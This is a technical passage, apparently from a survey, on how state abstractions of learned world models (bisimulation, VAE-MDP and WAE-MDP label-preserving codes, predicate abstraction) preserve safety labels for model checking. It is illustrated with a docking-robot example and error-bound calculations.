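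This relation is the right one for an agent whose only objective is reward. Bisimilar states in this sense have the same optimal value for every action, so merging them does not reduce the return the agent can achieve. Gelada and colleagues illustrate it with two frames of the Atari game Asteroids that differ only in the colours of the asteroids, which vary at random and do not affect play. An engineer whose propositions included "a red asteroid is on the screen" could not use the resulting abstraction, because its blocks would mix frames where this is true with frames where it is false.

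Suppose the docking robot receives a reward of 1 for the step in which it docks and 0 for every other step. The reward is 1 in states 2, 4 and 5 and 0 in states 1, 3 and 6, so refinement starts from the blocks {2, 4, 5} and {1, 3, 6}. The probability of entering {2, 4, 5} is 0.5 from state 1, 1 from state 3 and 0 from state 6, so the second block splits into three. The final partition is {1}, {3}, {2, 4, 5} and {6}.

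The returns in this model are exact. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, the expected return from state 1 is 0.855 in both the original and the quotient. But the hit state now shares a block with two safe ones. With an all-members label for this block, the checker computes a hit probability of 0. With an any-member label it computes 1, because every run passes through the block before docking. These bounds contain the true value of 0.05, but they are uninformative because every probability lies between 0 and 1.

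A different reward can also separate the labels, provided that every two states with different labels differ in reward for at least one action. If the robot receives −1 for each step it starts in contact with the wall, 1 for each step it starts in the dock and 0 otherwise, grouping states by reward gives exactly the partition by labels, and refinement continues as before. With k propositions, one could assign the weights 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 2^(k−1) and set the reward to the sum of the weights of the true propositions, which gives every label its own reward. An agent trained to maximise this sum would behave absurdly, so the sum is useful only as an extra prediction target, separate from the task reward.

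An ordinary task reward can fail to meet this condition even if it penalises collisions. If hitting the wall and running out of battery both carry a penalty of 1, the reward is the same for both, and states where the robot has hit the wall may share a block with states where its battery is empty.

The timing of the penalty also matters, because R(s, a) is assigned to the state in which the agent acts. Suppose the docking robot keeps its reward for docking and receives a penalty of 1 for the move that brings it into contact with the wall. The expected penalty of 0.1 is then assigned to state 3, while state 5 has the same reward and the same next state as states 2 and 4. The final partition is again {1}, {3}, {2, 4, 5} and {6}. A planner using this model would avoid hits correctly, but a model checker could not identify the *hit* states, because no block contains only states with that label.

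Differences in transitions may also separate states with different labels. If scraping the wall made the robot less likely to dock afterwards, state 5 would have different transitions from states 2 and 4, and a reward for docking alone would be enough to distinguish it. Someone would still have to check that every hit has such consequences.

DeepMDP and its successor, Deep Bisimulation for Control, use the reward-based relation to train encoders. DeepMDP minimises the errors in predicting the reward and the distribution over next latent states. *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction* (2020), which introduced Deep Bisimulation for Control, trains the distances between latent vectors to match the reward-based bisimulation distance. Its stated goal is to discard "any information that is *irrelevant* for control". If the reward is only for docking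 and a scrape has no later effect, the scrape is irrelevant. A trained network may still represent the scrape because training is never perfect, but the objective does not require it to.

Even rewards that separate the labels can be hard to learn from. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) discusses tasks in which the reward is mostly zero or nearly constant, and Allen and colleagues expect bisimulation methods to struggle when rewards are sparse. A penalty for rare collisions is sparse almost by definition. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that Deep Bisimulation for Control is prone to latent vectors that grow without bound or collapse together. *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the standard distance fails to separate some distinct situations and proposes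 a replacement that improves performance. Methods in this line of work still compare rewards and next states, so better training does not by itself add the labels to the comparison.

Some work weakens the relation further with π-bisimulation, which compares states only under a single policy π. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) explains that ordinary bisimulation compares states under all actions, including bad ones, so it often separates states that a sensible agent could treat alike. If π-bisimulation also required matching labels, it would suffice for checking one trained agent, because a fixed policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. It would not support a claim about every policy, and as Allen and colleagues note, the representation has to change whenever the policy does.

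### Simulation, when refinement stops early

An engineer may have to stop partition refinement early because the model is growing too large or the algorithm would never end. States in the same block still have the same label at that point, but they may have different transitions. Existential abstraction, which gives each block every transition that at least one of its states can make, then produces a finite model that *simulates* the original. This means that each state has the same label as its block and the block can match every transition the state can make, but the state may not be able to match every transition of the block.

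Clarke and colleagues' theorem therefore still applies when the finite model passes a requirement on all runs. It does not cover failures, or requirements that some run exist.

The docking robot's label partition, with blocks N = {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5} and {6}, shows all three cases. N has transitions to itself, to {5} and to {6}.

- The requirement "whenever the robot hits the wall, it docks in the next step" passes in the finite model, since {5} leads only to {6}. It is true of the robot.
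- "The robot eventually docks on every run" fails, because the finite model has a run that stays in N forever. It is also true of the robot, so this is a false alarm.
- "Some run from here reaches a hit" passes in N, but it is false in states 2 and 4.

In *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*, Ranzato and Tapparo use *strong preservation* to mean that a formula holds in the abstract model exactly when it holds in the original. Bisimulation ensures this for all of CTL. For ACTL, the part of CTL that quantifies only over all runs, it is enough for two states to simulate each other, a weaker condition than bisimilarity.

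Bisimulation is also stronger than LTL requires, because the truth of an LTL formula depends only on the label sequences of the infinite runs. Wagenmaker and Ozay use this in an algorithm that keeps each old block when adding a smaller block inside it, so blocks can overlap. When the algorithm stops, the finite model has the same infinite label sequences as the original. It stops whenever ordinary partition refinement does, and also in some cases where ordinary refinement runs forever.

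For designing a controller, they define transitions differently. One block has a transition to another only if *every* state in the first can move into the second. The controller can then make that move from any state in the block.

Probabilities make early stopping more awkward, because the robot moves into {5} with probability 0.1 from state 3 and 0 from the other members of N, so no single number is right for the whole block. One could average over the robot's visits. It visits N 2.45 times on average and moves from there into {5} 0.05 times, which gives a probability of about 0.02 per visit. The averaged chain gives the correct probability of 0.05 for F hit from the start, but it also gives a 2% chance of a hit on the first move, which is impossible from state 1. Allen and colleagues show more generally that such averages depend on the agent's policy and on how much of the history is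 considered. An average computed under one policy can therefore be wrong under another, even if every label is correct. Later sections describe sound alternatives that replace the average with a range, and methods that split only the blocks responsible for an inconclusive verdict.

### Stuttering, when the number of steps does not matter

A world model may take many small steps during which no proposition changes. Bisimulation distinguishes a state ten steps from the dock from one eleven steps away, because formulas can count steps using the next operator X. *Stuttering bisimulation*, also known as stuttering equivalence, ignores this difference, so it does not generally preserve formulas that use X.

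*An O(m log n) Algorithm for Stuttering Equivalence and Branching Bisimulation* (Groote and Wijs, 2016) keeps L(s) = L(t) as the first condition and relaxes the second. If s moves to s′, t may take several steps to reach a state related to s′, provided every state on the way is related to s. A further condition separates states that can stay among equally labelled states forever from those that cannot. Without it, a robot that is slow to dock and one that may never dock could look the same in the model.

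We start again from the docking robot's label partition, ignoring probabilities. States 1 to 4 can all reach state 6 without leaving their block, so {6} does not split it. Only states 1 and 3 can reach state 5 this way, so {5} splits the block. The result is {1, 3}, {2, 4}, {5} and {6}, one block fewer than with bisimulation. States 1 and 3 now count as equivalent because a hit is possible from both, although it takes an extra step from state 1.

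Ranzato and Tapparo pair this type of equivalence with CTL without X. The equivalence preserves unbounded requirements such as G ¬hit and ¬hit U dock, since they do not depend on how long the robot spends in each situation. It does not preserve a deadline such as "dock within ten steps", which amounts to a formula with nested next operators.

The saving can also disappear when requirements involve probabilities. The formula F hit, which contains no X, has probability 0.05 from state 1 and 0.1 from state 3. Any relation that preserves probabilistic requirements must therefore keep the two states separate, even if it ignores the number of steps. Song and colleagues define such relations for MDPs. For this robot, these relations could merge only states 2 and 4.

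Stuttering equivalence takes about as long to compute as ordinary bisimulation. Groote and Wijs gave an algorithm with the O(m log n) bound. *Stuttering equivalence is too slow!* (2016) showed that the published algorithm exceeded this bound on some inputs, and corrected it. *A simpler O(m log n) algorithm for branching bisimilarity* (2019) gave a simpler method for the closely related equivalence on systems whose transitions carry action names. Model checkers often run such a reduction before computing equivalences that take longer.

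## Building the labels into a learned discrete encoder

Partition refinement starts from the labels, so it needs a model whose states already have them. A learned encoder may have discarded the labels before partitioning begins. Delgrange and colleagues prevent this by writing the label into the latent state. Their model, the *variational MDP* (VAE-MDP), represents each environment state as a short string of bits and reserves some of them for the label.

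### Reserving bits for the label

The method starts from a policy already trained by reinforcement learning in an environment whose dynamics may be unknown. Running the policy produces *traces*, which record states, actions, rewards and labels. The traces are used to train a *variational autoencoder*, whose encoder compresses each state into bits and whose decoder tries to rebuild the state from them. The same training fits transition probabilities between the bit strings, a reward function, and a *distilled policy* that imitates the original but takes only the bits as input. If the environment has continuous actions, the method also learns a small set of discrete ones. The result is a finite MDP that a model checker can read.

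The first |AP| bits of an n-bit code hold the label, one bit for each proposition, and the encoder network sets only the remaining bits. For the docking robot, the code begins with 10 if the robot is scraping the wall, 01 if it has docked and 00 otherwise. Two situations with different labels therefore get different codes, however the network sets the remaining bits.

The guarantees below rest on Assumption 3.3 of Delgrange and colleagues, which says that a state and its code have the same label. The reserved bits make this true by construction and so rule out mixed fibres. The encoder must be a function, but during training it samples codes, so afterwards one keeps only the most likely code for each state.

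The price is a smaller share of the codes for everything else. Nine bits give 512 codes. With three propositions, six bits remain, which leaves 64 codes for each of the eight labels, and every further proposition halves that number. Delgrange and colleagues tested the method on five standard control problems, with these sizes:

| Environment | Bits | Propositions | Codes | Codes per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
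| CartPole | 9 | 2 | 512 | 128 |
| MountainCar | 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 128 |
| Acrobot | 13 | 7 | 8,192 | 64 |
| Pendulum | 13 | 4 | 8,192 | 512 |
| LunarLander | 16 | 6 | 65,536 | 1,024 |

The codes are this short so that model checkers can handle the resulting model. Some are wasted because the scheme reserves them for labels that cannot occur. In Pendulum, one proposition is true when the joint is within 60 degrees of a reference position and another when it is within 90 degrees. The first cannot be true without the second, so a quarter of the labels never occur and their 2,048 codes go unused.

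Correct label bits do not ensure that the non-label bits are useful. Variational autoencoders are prone to *posterior collapse*, in which the encoder ignores its input and gives almost every state the same code. In CartPole, an encoder trained on past transitions drawn uniformly at random ended up using two codes. If the non-label bits never change, the model has one state per label. For the docking robot, this is the label partition from the previous section, which has correct labels but misleading transitions.

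Delgrange and colleagues counter the collapse with a bonus for using many codes and a schedule that gradually changes the weights in the training objective. They also replay transitions more often if they have rare codes or high losses. Replaying rare codes should also help with hazards, since the encoder otherwise sees few examples of them.

### A distance that starts from the labels

A trained model is practically never bisimilar to its environment, so the question is how far it is from being so. The *label-based bisimulation distance* answers this with a number from 0 to 1. For a fixed policy and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the distance between states s and t is

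- d(s, t) = 1 if L(s) ≠ L(t), and
- d(s, t) = γ · W(s, t) if L(s) = L(t).

Here W(s, t) is the *Wasserstein distance* between the next-state distributions of s and t. A matching pairs the probability of each possible successor u of s with successors v of t, and W(s, t) is the smallest average of d(u, v) over all such matchings. The definition of d is recursive, but exactly one distance satisfies it. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

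With γ = 0.9, some distances in the docking robot's model are:

- d(4, 5) = 1, because *hit* is true only in state 5.
- d(2, 4) = 0, because the two states are bisimilar.
- d(3, 4) = 0.9. The labels agree, but state 4 leads to the dock and state 3 does not, so every matching of their successors costs 1.
- d(1, 3) = 0.414. The cheapest matching pairs state 2 with state 4 for half of the probability, at no cost. It pairs state 3 with state 4 for another 0.4, at a cost of 0.9, and state 3 with state 5 for the last 0.1, at a cost of 1. The average is 0.46, and multiplying by γ gives 0.414.

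The distance between states 3 and 4 is larger than the 0.1 difference in their hit probabilities because it covers every discounted property, including how soon the robot docks.

A discounted property weights an event that happens after k steps by γ^k. The discounted probability of F hit from state 1 is 0.05 · γ², because the robot needs two steps to reach state 5. As γ approaches 1, this approaches the ordinary probability of 0.05.

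### From the transition loss to a guarantee

Computing the distance exactly is intractable for a continuous environment, so Delgrange and colleagues bound it using the *transition loss*, written L_P here to distinguish it from the labelling function L. In each situation that the distilled policy visits, the finite model's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true probability of each possible next code and the probability that the model gives it. L_P is the long-run average of this error over all visits.

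Long-run averages are useless for a robot that docks and stays docked, because it ends up spending all its time in state 6. Delgrange and colleagues therefore assume that the environment is *ergodic*, which roughly means that the agent keeps returning to every part of it. Training in episodes has this effect because each episode starts afresh. We can give the docking robot the same property by sending it from state 6 back to state 1. It is then certain to hit the wall eventually, so we have to ask instead whether it hits the wall before docking, written ¬dock U hit. The probability of this from state 1 is still 0.05.

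Let D be the average distance between a situation and its code. The guarantee is

D ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ).

The proof uses the fact that a situation and its code have the same label. Only the second line of the definition therefore applies, and their distance is γ times the distance between what comes next in the environment and what comes next in the model. This second distance is at most the sum of two parts. Replacing the true next situation by its code adds D on average, because next situations occur with the same long-run frequencies as current ones. Correcting the model's probabilities adds at most L_P on average, because no distance exceeds 1. So D ≤ γ(D + L_P), and solving for D gives the bound. The same expression bounds the average error in the discounted probability of a reachability or reach-avoid property.

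The first step of the proof uses Assumption 3.3, and the bound is false without it. If an encoder gives states 4 and 5 the same code, labelled as free of hits, the transitions stay exact, as in the earlier merge of these two states. The transition loss L_P is then 0, so monitoring it alone would not reveal the wrong label on state 5. The formula gives D = 0, although state 5 is at distance 1 from its code.

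If some labels are wrong, the same argument gives D ≤ (m + γL_P) / (1 − γ), where m is the share of all visits that are to situations whose code has the wrong label. At γ = 0.99, mislabelling 1% of visits adds 1 to the bound. Distances never exceed 1, so this alone makes the bound useless. An encoder that gets its labels from a good but imperfect classifier therefore loses most of the guarantee.

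### How much the bound is worth

Delgrange and colleagues estimate the transition loss by running the distilled policy. At each step they take the probability the model assigned to the code that came next and subtract it from 1, then they average the results. After about 33,400 steps, this average is within 0.01 of its true value with 99.5% confidence. In most of their training runs, the average ended between 0.2 and 0.6.

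Since no two probabilities differ by more than 1, the bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires γ < 1 / (1 + L_P). With a loss of 0.2, γ must be under 0.83, and with a loss of 0.6, under 0.63. At γ = 0.83, a collision twenty steps ahead counts about 2% as much as a collision now. A robot that plans more than a few steps ahead needs a γ much closer to 1, where the bound is uninformative at these losses. Delgrange and colleagues write that the measured losses are themselves upper bounds on the expected distance, but by their formula this holds only for γ up to 0.5, because the factor γ / (1 − γ) is greater than 1 above that.

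The estimate is part of the problem because it is an upper bound on L_P that also includes genuine randomness. If the robot turns left or right with equal probability, even a perfect model assigns the observed outcome a probability of only 0.5.

The docking robot, restarted after each docking, shows how much slack this creates. If the encoder has three bits, two for the label and one free, the four unlabelled states must share two codes. A sensible grouping is {1, 3} and {2, 4}. This example assumes that the model's probabilities are averages over the robot's visits and that γ = 0.9.

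| | Six separate states | Three-bit code |
|---|---|---|
| True transition loss | 0 | 0.095 |
| Bound from the true loss | 0 | 0.86 |
| Loss as estimated from samples | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Bound from the estimate | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Actual average error, hit before docking | 0 | 0.007 |

The compressed model is good on average for this property, and its estimated loss is at the low end of the published range, but the bound cannot certify it. The bound does not give a useful certificate even for the exact model, so a large bound does not mean that a model is bad, only that the evidence for it has to come from somewhere else.

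Delgrange and colleagues also bound the distance between two individual states that share a code. If ξ(s) is the share of visits that go to state s, then

d(s, t) ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s) + 1/ξ(t)).

The reason is that an average over all visits can hide a large distance in a state the policy rarely visits. In the restarted docking model, one visit in 70 is to state 5. Suppose half of these scrapes are harmless, half bend a wheel, and the encoder gives both the same code. Each kind then accounts for one visit in 140, and the factor in brackets is 280. At γ = 0.9, the bound drops below 1 only if the transition loss is under 0.0004. The guarantee is therefore weakest for rare, unsafe situations, where an engineer most needs to know whether the encoder has merged states that behave differently. In a continuous environment, a single state usually has probability zero, so the pairwise bound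 is infinite. The argument still applies to a region, where the average distance is at most D divided by the region's share of visits.

### The Wasserstein version

The training objective of the VAE-MDP uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence in place of the transition loss. The two measure how far apart distributions are in different ways, so successful training does not by itself guarantee a small transition loss. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, by the same three researchers, replaces that objective with one that includes the quantities in the bounds. The new model, the WAE-MDP, distilled policies up to ten times faster. Its codes did not collapse, so it needs neither the special replay buffers nor the changing weights.

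The code still reserves |AP| bits for the label. The network produces the other n − |AP| bits, and the program appends them to the label. The encoder is now deterministic from the start, so there is no need to pick a most likely code afterwards.

In *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, the model (WAE-MDP) also predicts the label bits in sequence, each one given those before it, so it can learn that two propositions exclude each other. The earlier transition network predicted each bit of the next code separately, as if the bits were independent. The paper shows what can go wrong with that approach in a four-state chain with the propositions *goal* and *unsafe*. From the initial state, the system moves to the goal with probability 1/2 and to each of two unsafe states with probability 1/4. Each label bit therefore equals 1 with probability 1/2. A model that treats the bits as independent gives probability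 1/4 to a next state that is both *goal* and *unsafe* and another 1/4 to one that is neither, although both are impossible.

In its evaluation, the 2021 work had avoided this flaw by counting transitions between codes over 200,000 simulated steps and using the frequencies instead of the network's predictions. Counting works well for codes that the policy visits often. But the LunarLander model has 65,536 codes and five actions, so it has more code-action pairs than there were steps, and a pair that occurs only once is assigned its one observed successor with probability 1.

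The later experiments also use model checking to compute, for each environment, the discounted probability that the agent fails before the episode ends, with γ = 0.99. Failing means reaching an unsafe position or angle in CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal in MountainCar and Acrobot, and not reaching the safe region and staying there in Pendulum. The last column applies the label-based bound to the reported losses.

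| Environment | Codes | Estimated transition loss | Discounted failure probability | Bound on the average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 0.032 | 40 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 0 | 38 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 0.002 | 64 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 0.070 | 13 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 0.035 | 53 |

None of the bounds is informative about probabilities of a few per cent. The discount makes the failure probabilities look smaller than they are, since a failure at step 100 is weighted by only 0.37. The researchers also ran each distilled policy in the real environment and compared its discounted return with the model's. The difference ranged from 0.04 in LunarLander to 4.3 in Pendulum. This comparison is more informative than the bound, but a model can predict returns well and still be wrong about how often the agent fails.

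### Correct labels now, wrong labels next

The reserved bits are always right for a situation given to the encoder. But the model checker uses the encoder only for the initial state. After that, it follows the learned transition probabilities from code to code, and those include a prediction of the next label.

An error in that prediction counts as a transition error, and it can change the verdict even if it adds little to the loss. Suppose the docking model is perfect except that it gives state 3 a 1% chance of leading to a scrape, when the true chance is 10%. The computed probability of a hit falls from 0.05 to 0.005, so the robot passes a 1% limit even though its true probability of a hit is five times that. The error in state 3 is 0.09, but only one visit in seven is to state 3, so L_P is about 0.013. That is a tenth of the lowest loss in the table above, so an engineer who compared models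 by transition loss would rate this one as excellent.

A separate check on each label bit would catch the mistake. The 33,400 steps that Delgrange and colleagues need for their estimate would contain about 480 scrapes, enough to show that the model predicts far too few. The check works only for hazards that occur in the data. A hazard that occurs once in a million steps would probably not appear there, and the loss would hardly change if the model left it out.

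The data may also leave out states that the agent later visits. In his 2026 agenda, Delgrange calls current estimates of abstraction error "conservative and often static", because they assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored state space. In his warehouse example, an agent trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut that appears to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the agent has never seen the forklifts that use it. Reserved bits would label a forklift collision correctly, but only once it had happened and the planner could no longer avoid it.

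Delgrange proposes estimating the error locally and updating it as the agent collects data, so that the verifier can mark a rarely visited route as uncertified. He would build on *safe policy improvement*, in which an agent adopts a new policy only if it is better under every model consistent with the data. *Deep SPI* (2025) pursues this aim with learned world models. In Delgrange's view, recent work in this direction extends the theorems to deep reinforcement learning but does not yet offer practical algorithms that use the world model to choose actions.

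### Who computes the label

The method assumes a known labelling function that a program can evaluate for every state to be encoded. This is easy in the five test environments, where the state is a short list of positions, angles and velocities. Most propositions are threshold tests on these values, such as whether the car has reached the target position.

A robot with a camera has no variable for "touching the wall". A simulator can supply the label during training, but the robot also needs it at every step after deployment, because the distilled policy takes the whole code as its input, including the label bits. A contact sensor could provide the label, but the proposition would then strictly be "the sensor reports contact". If an image classifier replaces the labelling function, Assumption 3.3 is false whenever the classifier is wrong, and the term m returns to the bound.

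The propositions also have to be fixed before training. Adding one later only requires the encoder to append another bit, but that doubles the number of possible codes and means estimating the transition probabilities again.

### World models made of named concepts

If no program can compute the labels, the encoder has to learn them. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues, 2026) does this with a latent state that consists entirely of named propositions. Its *concept-grounded world model* works in grid worlds. The encoder takes an image and assigns each concept in each cell, such as "the agent is in row 1, column 2", a degree of truth between 0 and 1.

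The encoder is trained without labels for which concepts are true in each image. It learns from rules written in a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs, such as "the agent is never in the same cell as a wall". It also learns from rules of another kind, each with one yes-or-no label, such as whether the run ever reached the goal. Fuzzy logic makes the rules differentiable, so training can adjust the encoder until its concepts satisfy the rules and agree with the labels. The part that predicts the next state has no learned parameters and applies given transition rules.

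Labels can satisfy the rules and still be wrong. One constraint says that if the agent moves right and stays where it is, the cell to its right is a wall. An encoder can satisfy this by never detecting the agent. Andreoni and colleagues prevent this by letting the constraint change only the network's prediction about the wall, and without such measures the encoder learned the concepts poorly. The result also depended on the choice of fuzzy logic. The encoder learned the concepts when "and" meant multiplying the degrees of truth, but failed at every training set size when "and" meant taking the smaller one.

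With the right choices, the encoder recognised the concepts in test images almost perfectly, even when trained on only 50 runs. For a single image, a simple classifier trained on the true concepts could read them just as well from the latent state of LeWorldModel, a world model with an ordinary learned latent state. But the classifier's accuracy fell as LeWorldModel predicted further ahead, while the concept-grounded model stayed accurate because its transition rules were exact. For a version of the game where a door opened and closed at every step, the researchers replaced the concept-grounded model's transition rules without retraining the encoder. It then reached the goal in 94.9% of tests, compared with 7.2% for LeWorldModel.

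This success depends on assumptions that the VAE-MDP does not need. Andreoni and colleagues assume complete knowledge of how the environment works, no randomness, and images that show everything relevant. An engineer with exact transition rules already has a model to check, and uses the encoder to identify which of the model's states the robot is in. The encoder's labels are also still predictions. A perfect score on test images is good evidence that the labels will be correct on similar images, but it does not make Assumption 3.3 true by construction. A degree of truth of 0.5 is not a definite label, so somebody would have to choose a threshold and account for the cases near it before a standard model checker could use such states.

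Other recent models combine named and unnamed parts. Andreoni and colleagues describe one by Tamassia and colleagues (2026) that predicts symbolic properties from a learned latent state and can use them to define rewards. They also cite Bizzaro and Serafini (2026), whose discrete variables have no predefined meaning, so a classifier must link them to concepts after training. In both models, the latent state can keep details that no proposition covers, but neither model requires situations with different labels to have different codes.

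## Cutting the latent space along the predicates

The encoders in the previous section write the label into the code, so training them requires the labels. In a continuous latent space, the engineer can instead draw the borders between abstract states where the labels change. Researchers in program verification call this *predicate abstraction*, where a *predicate* is a condition on the state, such as "the wall is more than 5 cm away". The engineer picks a list of predicates, and two states belong to the same abstract state, or *cell*, exactly when they agree on the truth value of every predicate on the list.

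If the list includes the atomic propositions, no cell contains states with different labels. The same is true if each proposition is a combination of listed predicates, as when "inside the dock" means that four inequalities hold at once. Adding predicates never puts states with different labels into the same cell, because it only splits existing cells.

### Computing the transitions

Graf and Saidi, in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (1997), described how to build such a model automatically for a program with infinitely many states. Their tool starts from the initial cell and uses the theorem prover PVS to find the successors of each cell it reaches. For each step the program can take and each predicate, the tool tries to prove that the predicate must be true after the step, and then that it must be false. If it can prove neither, it adds successor cells for both values.

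Suppose a robot's program contains the step "if the distance d to the wall is more than 5 cm, move 3 cm closer", and the predicates are d ≤ 0 (a hit) and d > 5. No distance satisfies both, so only three of the four combinations contain any distances and count as cells. After a step from the cell d > 5, the distance is more than 2 cm, so the prover can rule out a hit. It cannot prove or rule out d > 5, because 6 cm becomes 3 cm but 10 cm becomes 7 cm. The cell therefore has two successors, itself and the cell 0 < d ≤ 5.

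A proof can also fail because the prover is too weak. The finite model may then contain a transition that no state can make, but it still includes every transition that some state can make. So if the model passes a check of a requirement on all runs, that result is reliable, as with existential abstraction.

With p program steps and l predicates, one cell takes about 2pl proofs. Graf and Saidi therefore considered at most a few thousand successor computations practical. Their abstract model of the alternating bit protocol, which resends messages over an unreliable channel, had only 5 states and took 34 proofs and 68 seconds.

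*Progress on Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems using Predicate Abstraction* (Alur, Dang and Ivančić, 2003) applies the idea to systems that move continuously and switch between modes, such as a cruise controller. The predicates are linear inequalities, so each cell is a polyhedron. The method uses a reachability tool instead of a theorem prover. The tool computes polyhedra that cover everything the system can reach from a cell and checks which other cells they touch. It only has to determine whether two cells are connected, so it can stop as soon as it finds an overlap. The method requires linear dynamics within each mode, which a neural network does not have.

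How well this method works depends heavily on the list of predicates. In *Predicate Abstraction for Reachability Analysis of Hybrid Systems*, Alur, Dang and Ivančić prove that a suitable list exists for any system that stays at least a fixed distance from the unsafe states, if the requirement covers only a limited time and a limited number of mode switches. Finding that list can still be hard. For programs, Graf and Saidi recommend the conditions in the program's "if" statements, but a learned world model has no such statements.

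### How many cells there are

With k predicates there are 2^k combinations of truth values, so ten predicates allow 1,024. In a space with few dimensions, most of these combinations are impossible. Ten predicates whose boundaries are straight lines divide a plane into at most 56 cells. If the lines are added one at a time, the j-th line crosses at most j − 1 earlier lines, so it passes through at most j cells and cuts each of them in two. The plane starts as one cell, so the total is at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 56.

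In d dimensions, each linear predicate cuts the space along a flat surface, and k cuts make at most C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d) cells, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the k predicates. For ten predicates this gives:

| Dimensions | Largest number of cells |
|---|---|
| 2 | 56 |
| 3 | 176 |
| 5 | 638 |
| 10 or more | 1,024 |

One of the cruise controllers that Alur and colleagues analysed has 5 continuous variables and 17 predicates. That allows 131,072 combinations of truth values in each mode, but by this formula at most 9,402 are nonempty. To avoid listing the others, their tool cuts the space along one predicate at a time and discards empty pieces before the next cut. TuLiP builds its proposition-preserving partitions in a similar way. It starts with the whole space as one region without propositions, then splits it by each proposition's region in turn.

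These counts are for single straight cuts. A rectangular obstacle in the plane needs four cuts, so two obstacles may already use eight of the ten lines.

A latent space with thousands of dimensions, like those of the Dreamer models, has room for all 1,024 combinations. A model checker can easily handle that many states, but the transitions between them still have to be computed, and they are usually imprecise when the cells are this large. Adding a grid makes the cells smaller, but their number grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten intervals per dimension, a grid has 100 cells in 2 dimensions and 10^26 in 26. This is a strong reason to look for a latent space with very few dimensions before cutting it.

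### Why a finer grid is not enough

Refining a grid makes the mixed cells along a slanted or curved boundary smaller, but it also creates more of them. Suppose the latent space is a square with coordinates x and y between 0 and 1, and *hit* is true where y > x. A 10 × 10 grid then has 10 mixed cells, all on the diagonal, and a 100 × 100 grid has 100.

A single cut along y = x produces two cells, and neither is mixed. If two cells are too coarse to model the transitions, the engineer can combine the cut with the grid. The cut divides each of the 10 diagonal cells in two, so the 10 × 10 grid becomes 110 cells, each with a definite label.

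How much harm the mixed cells do depends on how often the system visits them. With an any-member label for *hit*, the 10 × 10 grid wrongly counts 5% of the square as hits, and the 100 × 100 grid only 0.5%. But a robot that drives along a wall may spend most of its time in the mislabeled strip, and the checker would then report a possible hit at almost every step.

Cutting the latent space along a predicate's boundary requires a formula for that boundary. If the boundary is curved, the tool that computes the transitions must be able to handle curved cells. In a learned latent space there is usually no formula, because the encoder determines where the states that satisfy the predicate end up.

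### Cutting along a learned classifier

One way to get a formula is to train a classifier that predicts from a latent state whether *hit* is true, and then to cut along its decision boundary. All latent states in a cell then have the same predicted label. Whether they have the same true label is a different question. Let H be the set of all environment states in which *hit* is true. A cell q is free of hits only if

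φ(s) is not in q, for every s in H.

This is a statement about everything the encoder does with H, and a test set contains only some of the states in H.

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *RepV*, train such a boundary for robot plans written as text. A language model judges whether a plan obeys a rule and explains its judgement. A small network then maps the plan and the explanation to a low-dimensional latent space, where a linear boundary separates "safe" from "unsafe" points. Here, "safe" means that the language model's judgement agrees with a model checker's verdict, even if the verdict is that the plan breaks the rule.

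The classifier was right more than 90% of the time in each of four test domains. Yang and colleagues also estimate the probability that a judgement is correct from the point's distance to the centre of the nearest cluster. They calibrate this estimate on plans that the model checker has already judged, so it describes similar plans on average. It does not show that every plan on one side of the boundary has the same true label. A model checker that treated the two sides as labelled states would therefore sometimes use wrong labels.

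If a classifier for the docking robot put state 5, the scrape, on the side without hits, the checker would report a hit probability of 0, as it did with the majority label on the block {4, 5}, but here no cell would look mixed.

### Carrying the true regions through the encoder

Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) avoid the classifier in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*. They start from regions an engineer has defined in the original state space and work out where the encoder maps them. As in ¬hit U dock, the system must reach a goal region without entering any unsafe region on the way, and it must also stay inside a given domain. The dynamics may be unknown, but a data set of states paired with their successors is available.

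A toy encoder shows why the unsafe regions and the goal are treated differently. Suppose the environment state consists of two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1, and the encoder keeps only their sum, z = x + y.

- *Unsafe region.* A state is unsafe if x and y are both between 0.4 and 0.5. These states have z between 0.8 and 1, so this entire interval must count as unsafe. It also contains safe states, such as x = 0.1 and y = 0.8.
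- *Goal.* A state is in the goal if x and y are both at most 0.2. These states have z between 0 and 0.4. But the state x = 0.3, y = 0 is outside the goal and has z = 0.3. Only the interval from 0 to 0.2 can count as the goal, because every state outside the goal has z above 0.2.

The unsafe regions therefore grow and the goal shrinks, as with the any-member label for *hit* and the all-members label for *dock* in the earlier section on mixed blocks. This also handles mixed fibres, because although the encoder still gives some safe and unsafe states the same code, the finite model always treats that code as unsafe.

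Inspecting a neural network doesn't reveal these intervals, so Reed and colleagues estimate them from samples. They draw N points from a region, encode them and take the *convex hull* of the results, the smallest convex set that contains them all. The hull may miss parts of the region's true image, so they enlarge it by a distance ε in every direction, choosing ε so that the enlarged hull contains the whole image with probability at least 1 − δ.

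The method enlarges the hull of each unsafe region in this way. For the goal, it divides everything outside the goal into convex pieces, computes an enlarged hull for each, and subtracts these from the goal's hull. This leaves only latent points that no state outside the goal can reach. The same procedure shrinks the domain. Each cell of the partition must then lie either entirely inside or entirely outside each of the resulting regions. An extension to all of LTL, explained in the next section, treats every proposition and its negation separately.

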